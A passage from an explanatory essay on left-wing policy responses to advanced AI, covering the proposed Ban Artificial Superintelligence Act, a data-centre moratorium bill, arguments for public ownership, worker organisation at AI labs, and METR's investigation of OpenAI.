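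The most prominent proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which US senator Bernie Sanders and congressman Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules. The agency would monitor the most advanced systems and oversee the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements.

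In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence more broadly than Bostrom does. Their definition includes any system that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also includes any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Because the first part only requires a system to match human performance, it could apply to systems not far beyond today's best.

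The bill combines the two sides of the argument. Its sponsors blame "AI oligarchs", which is close to the redescription claim, but the bill would not transfer ownership of any company. Its ban would apply regardless of who owned the system, as the alignment researchers' objection implies it should.

An earlier bill did more to connect present harms with future ones. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in March, would stop data centre construction until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. According to *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*, that law would have to cover working families' well-being, civil rights and "the future of humanity". *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) adds that new data centres would need local approval and union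 labour, and could not raise people's electricity bills or receive public subsidies.

Neither bill is law. When Sanders and Casar announced theirs, Axios reported that it was unclear how much support it would get, although Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus (*Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). In a Senate speech on 1 December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and said he would "rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, 2026). Gioino notes that only the president can declare a national emergency, but that Sanders will have a Senate majority behind him when he tries again in January (*Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, 2026).

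### Ownership, organisation and public control

The remedies on the left differ in which kinds of autonomy they would limit.

Common ownership mainly concerns whose purposes AI serves. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that something as dangerous as a weapon of mass destruction can't be left to oligarchs. Pasquinelli mentions proposals to turn the big data monopolies into public services or build public alternatives to them. He thinks political change has to come before technical change, and that writing ethical rules into machines is "highly insufficient" because it leaves the political function of automation unchanged. Chapman (2026), in *AI Socialism*, describes similar arguments by the activist Zhao Levi, who attacks the ownership of AI in the *Anti-AI Manifesto* but hopes the technology can free people from drudgery.

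A single public owner could end the race between labs within one country. But public ownership could also put all advanced systems in the hands of a government that wanted to use them for war, as the World Socialist Web Site fears, and it would leave the technical problem unsolved.

Workers' organisation is a more direct form of control. O'Sullivan mentions unions that have negotiated limits on management by algorithm and demanded the right to audit the software. Staff at the AI labs may have even more power. In 2023, OpenAI's employees made the board bring back the chief executive by threatening to leave. This shows how much they could do if they refused to work on a dangerous model. But employees won't necessarily be cautious, and their power will shrink as AI does more of the labs' work.

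Public control can start before anyone settles who should own the companies, for example with investigations. METR investigated OpenAI by invitation in late July and August 2026, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR stands by its conclusions but admits that, in some of its judgements about drafting and redaction, it considered the risk that other companies would refuse to let investigators in. One commenter on the forum copy wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US transport safety board gets after a crash, with a law to compel companies that don't agree to it.
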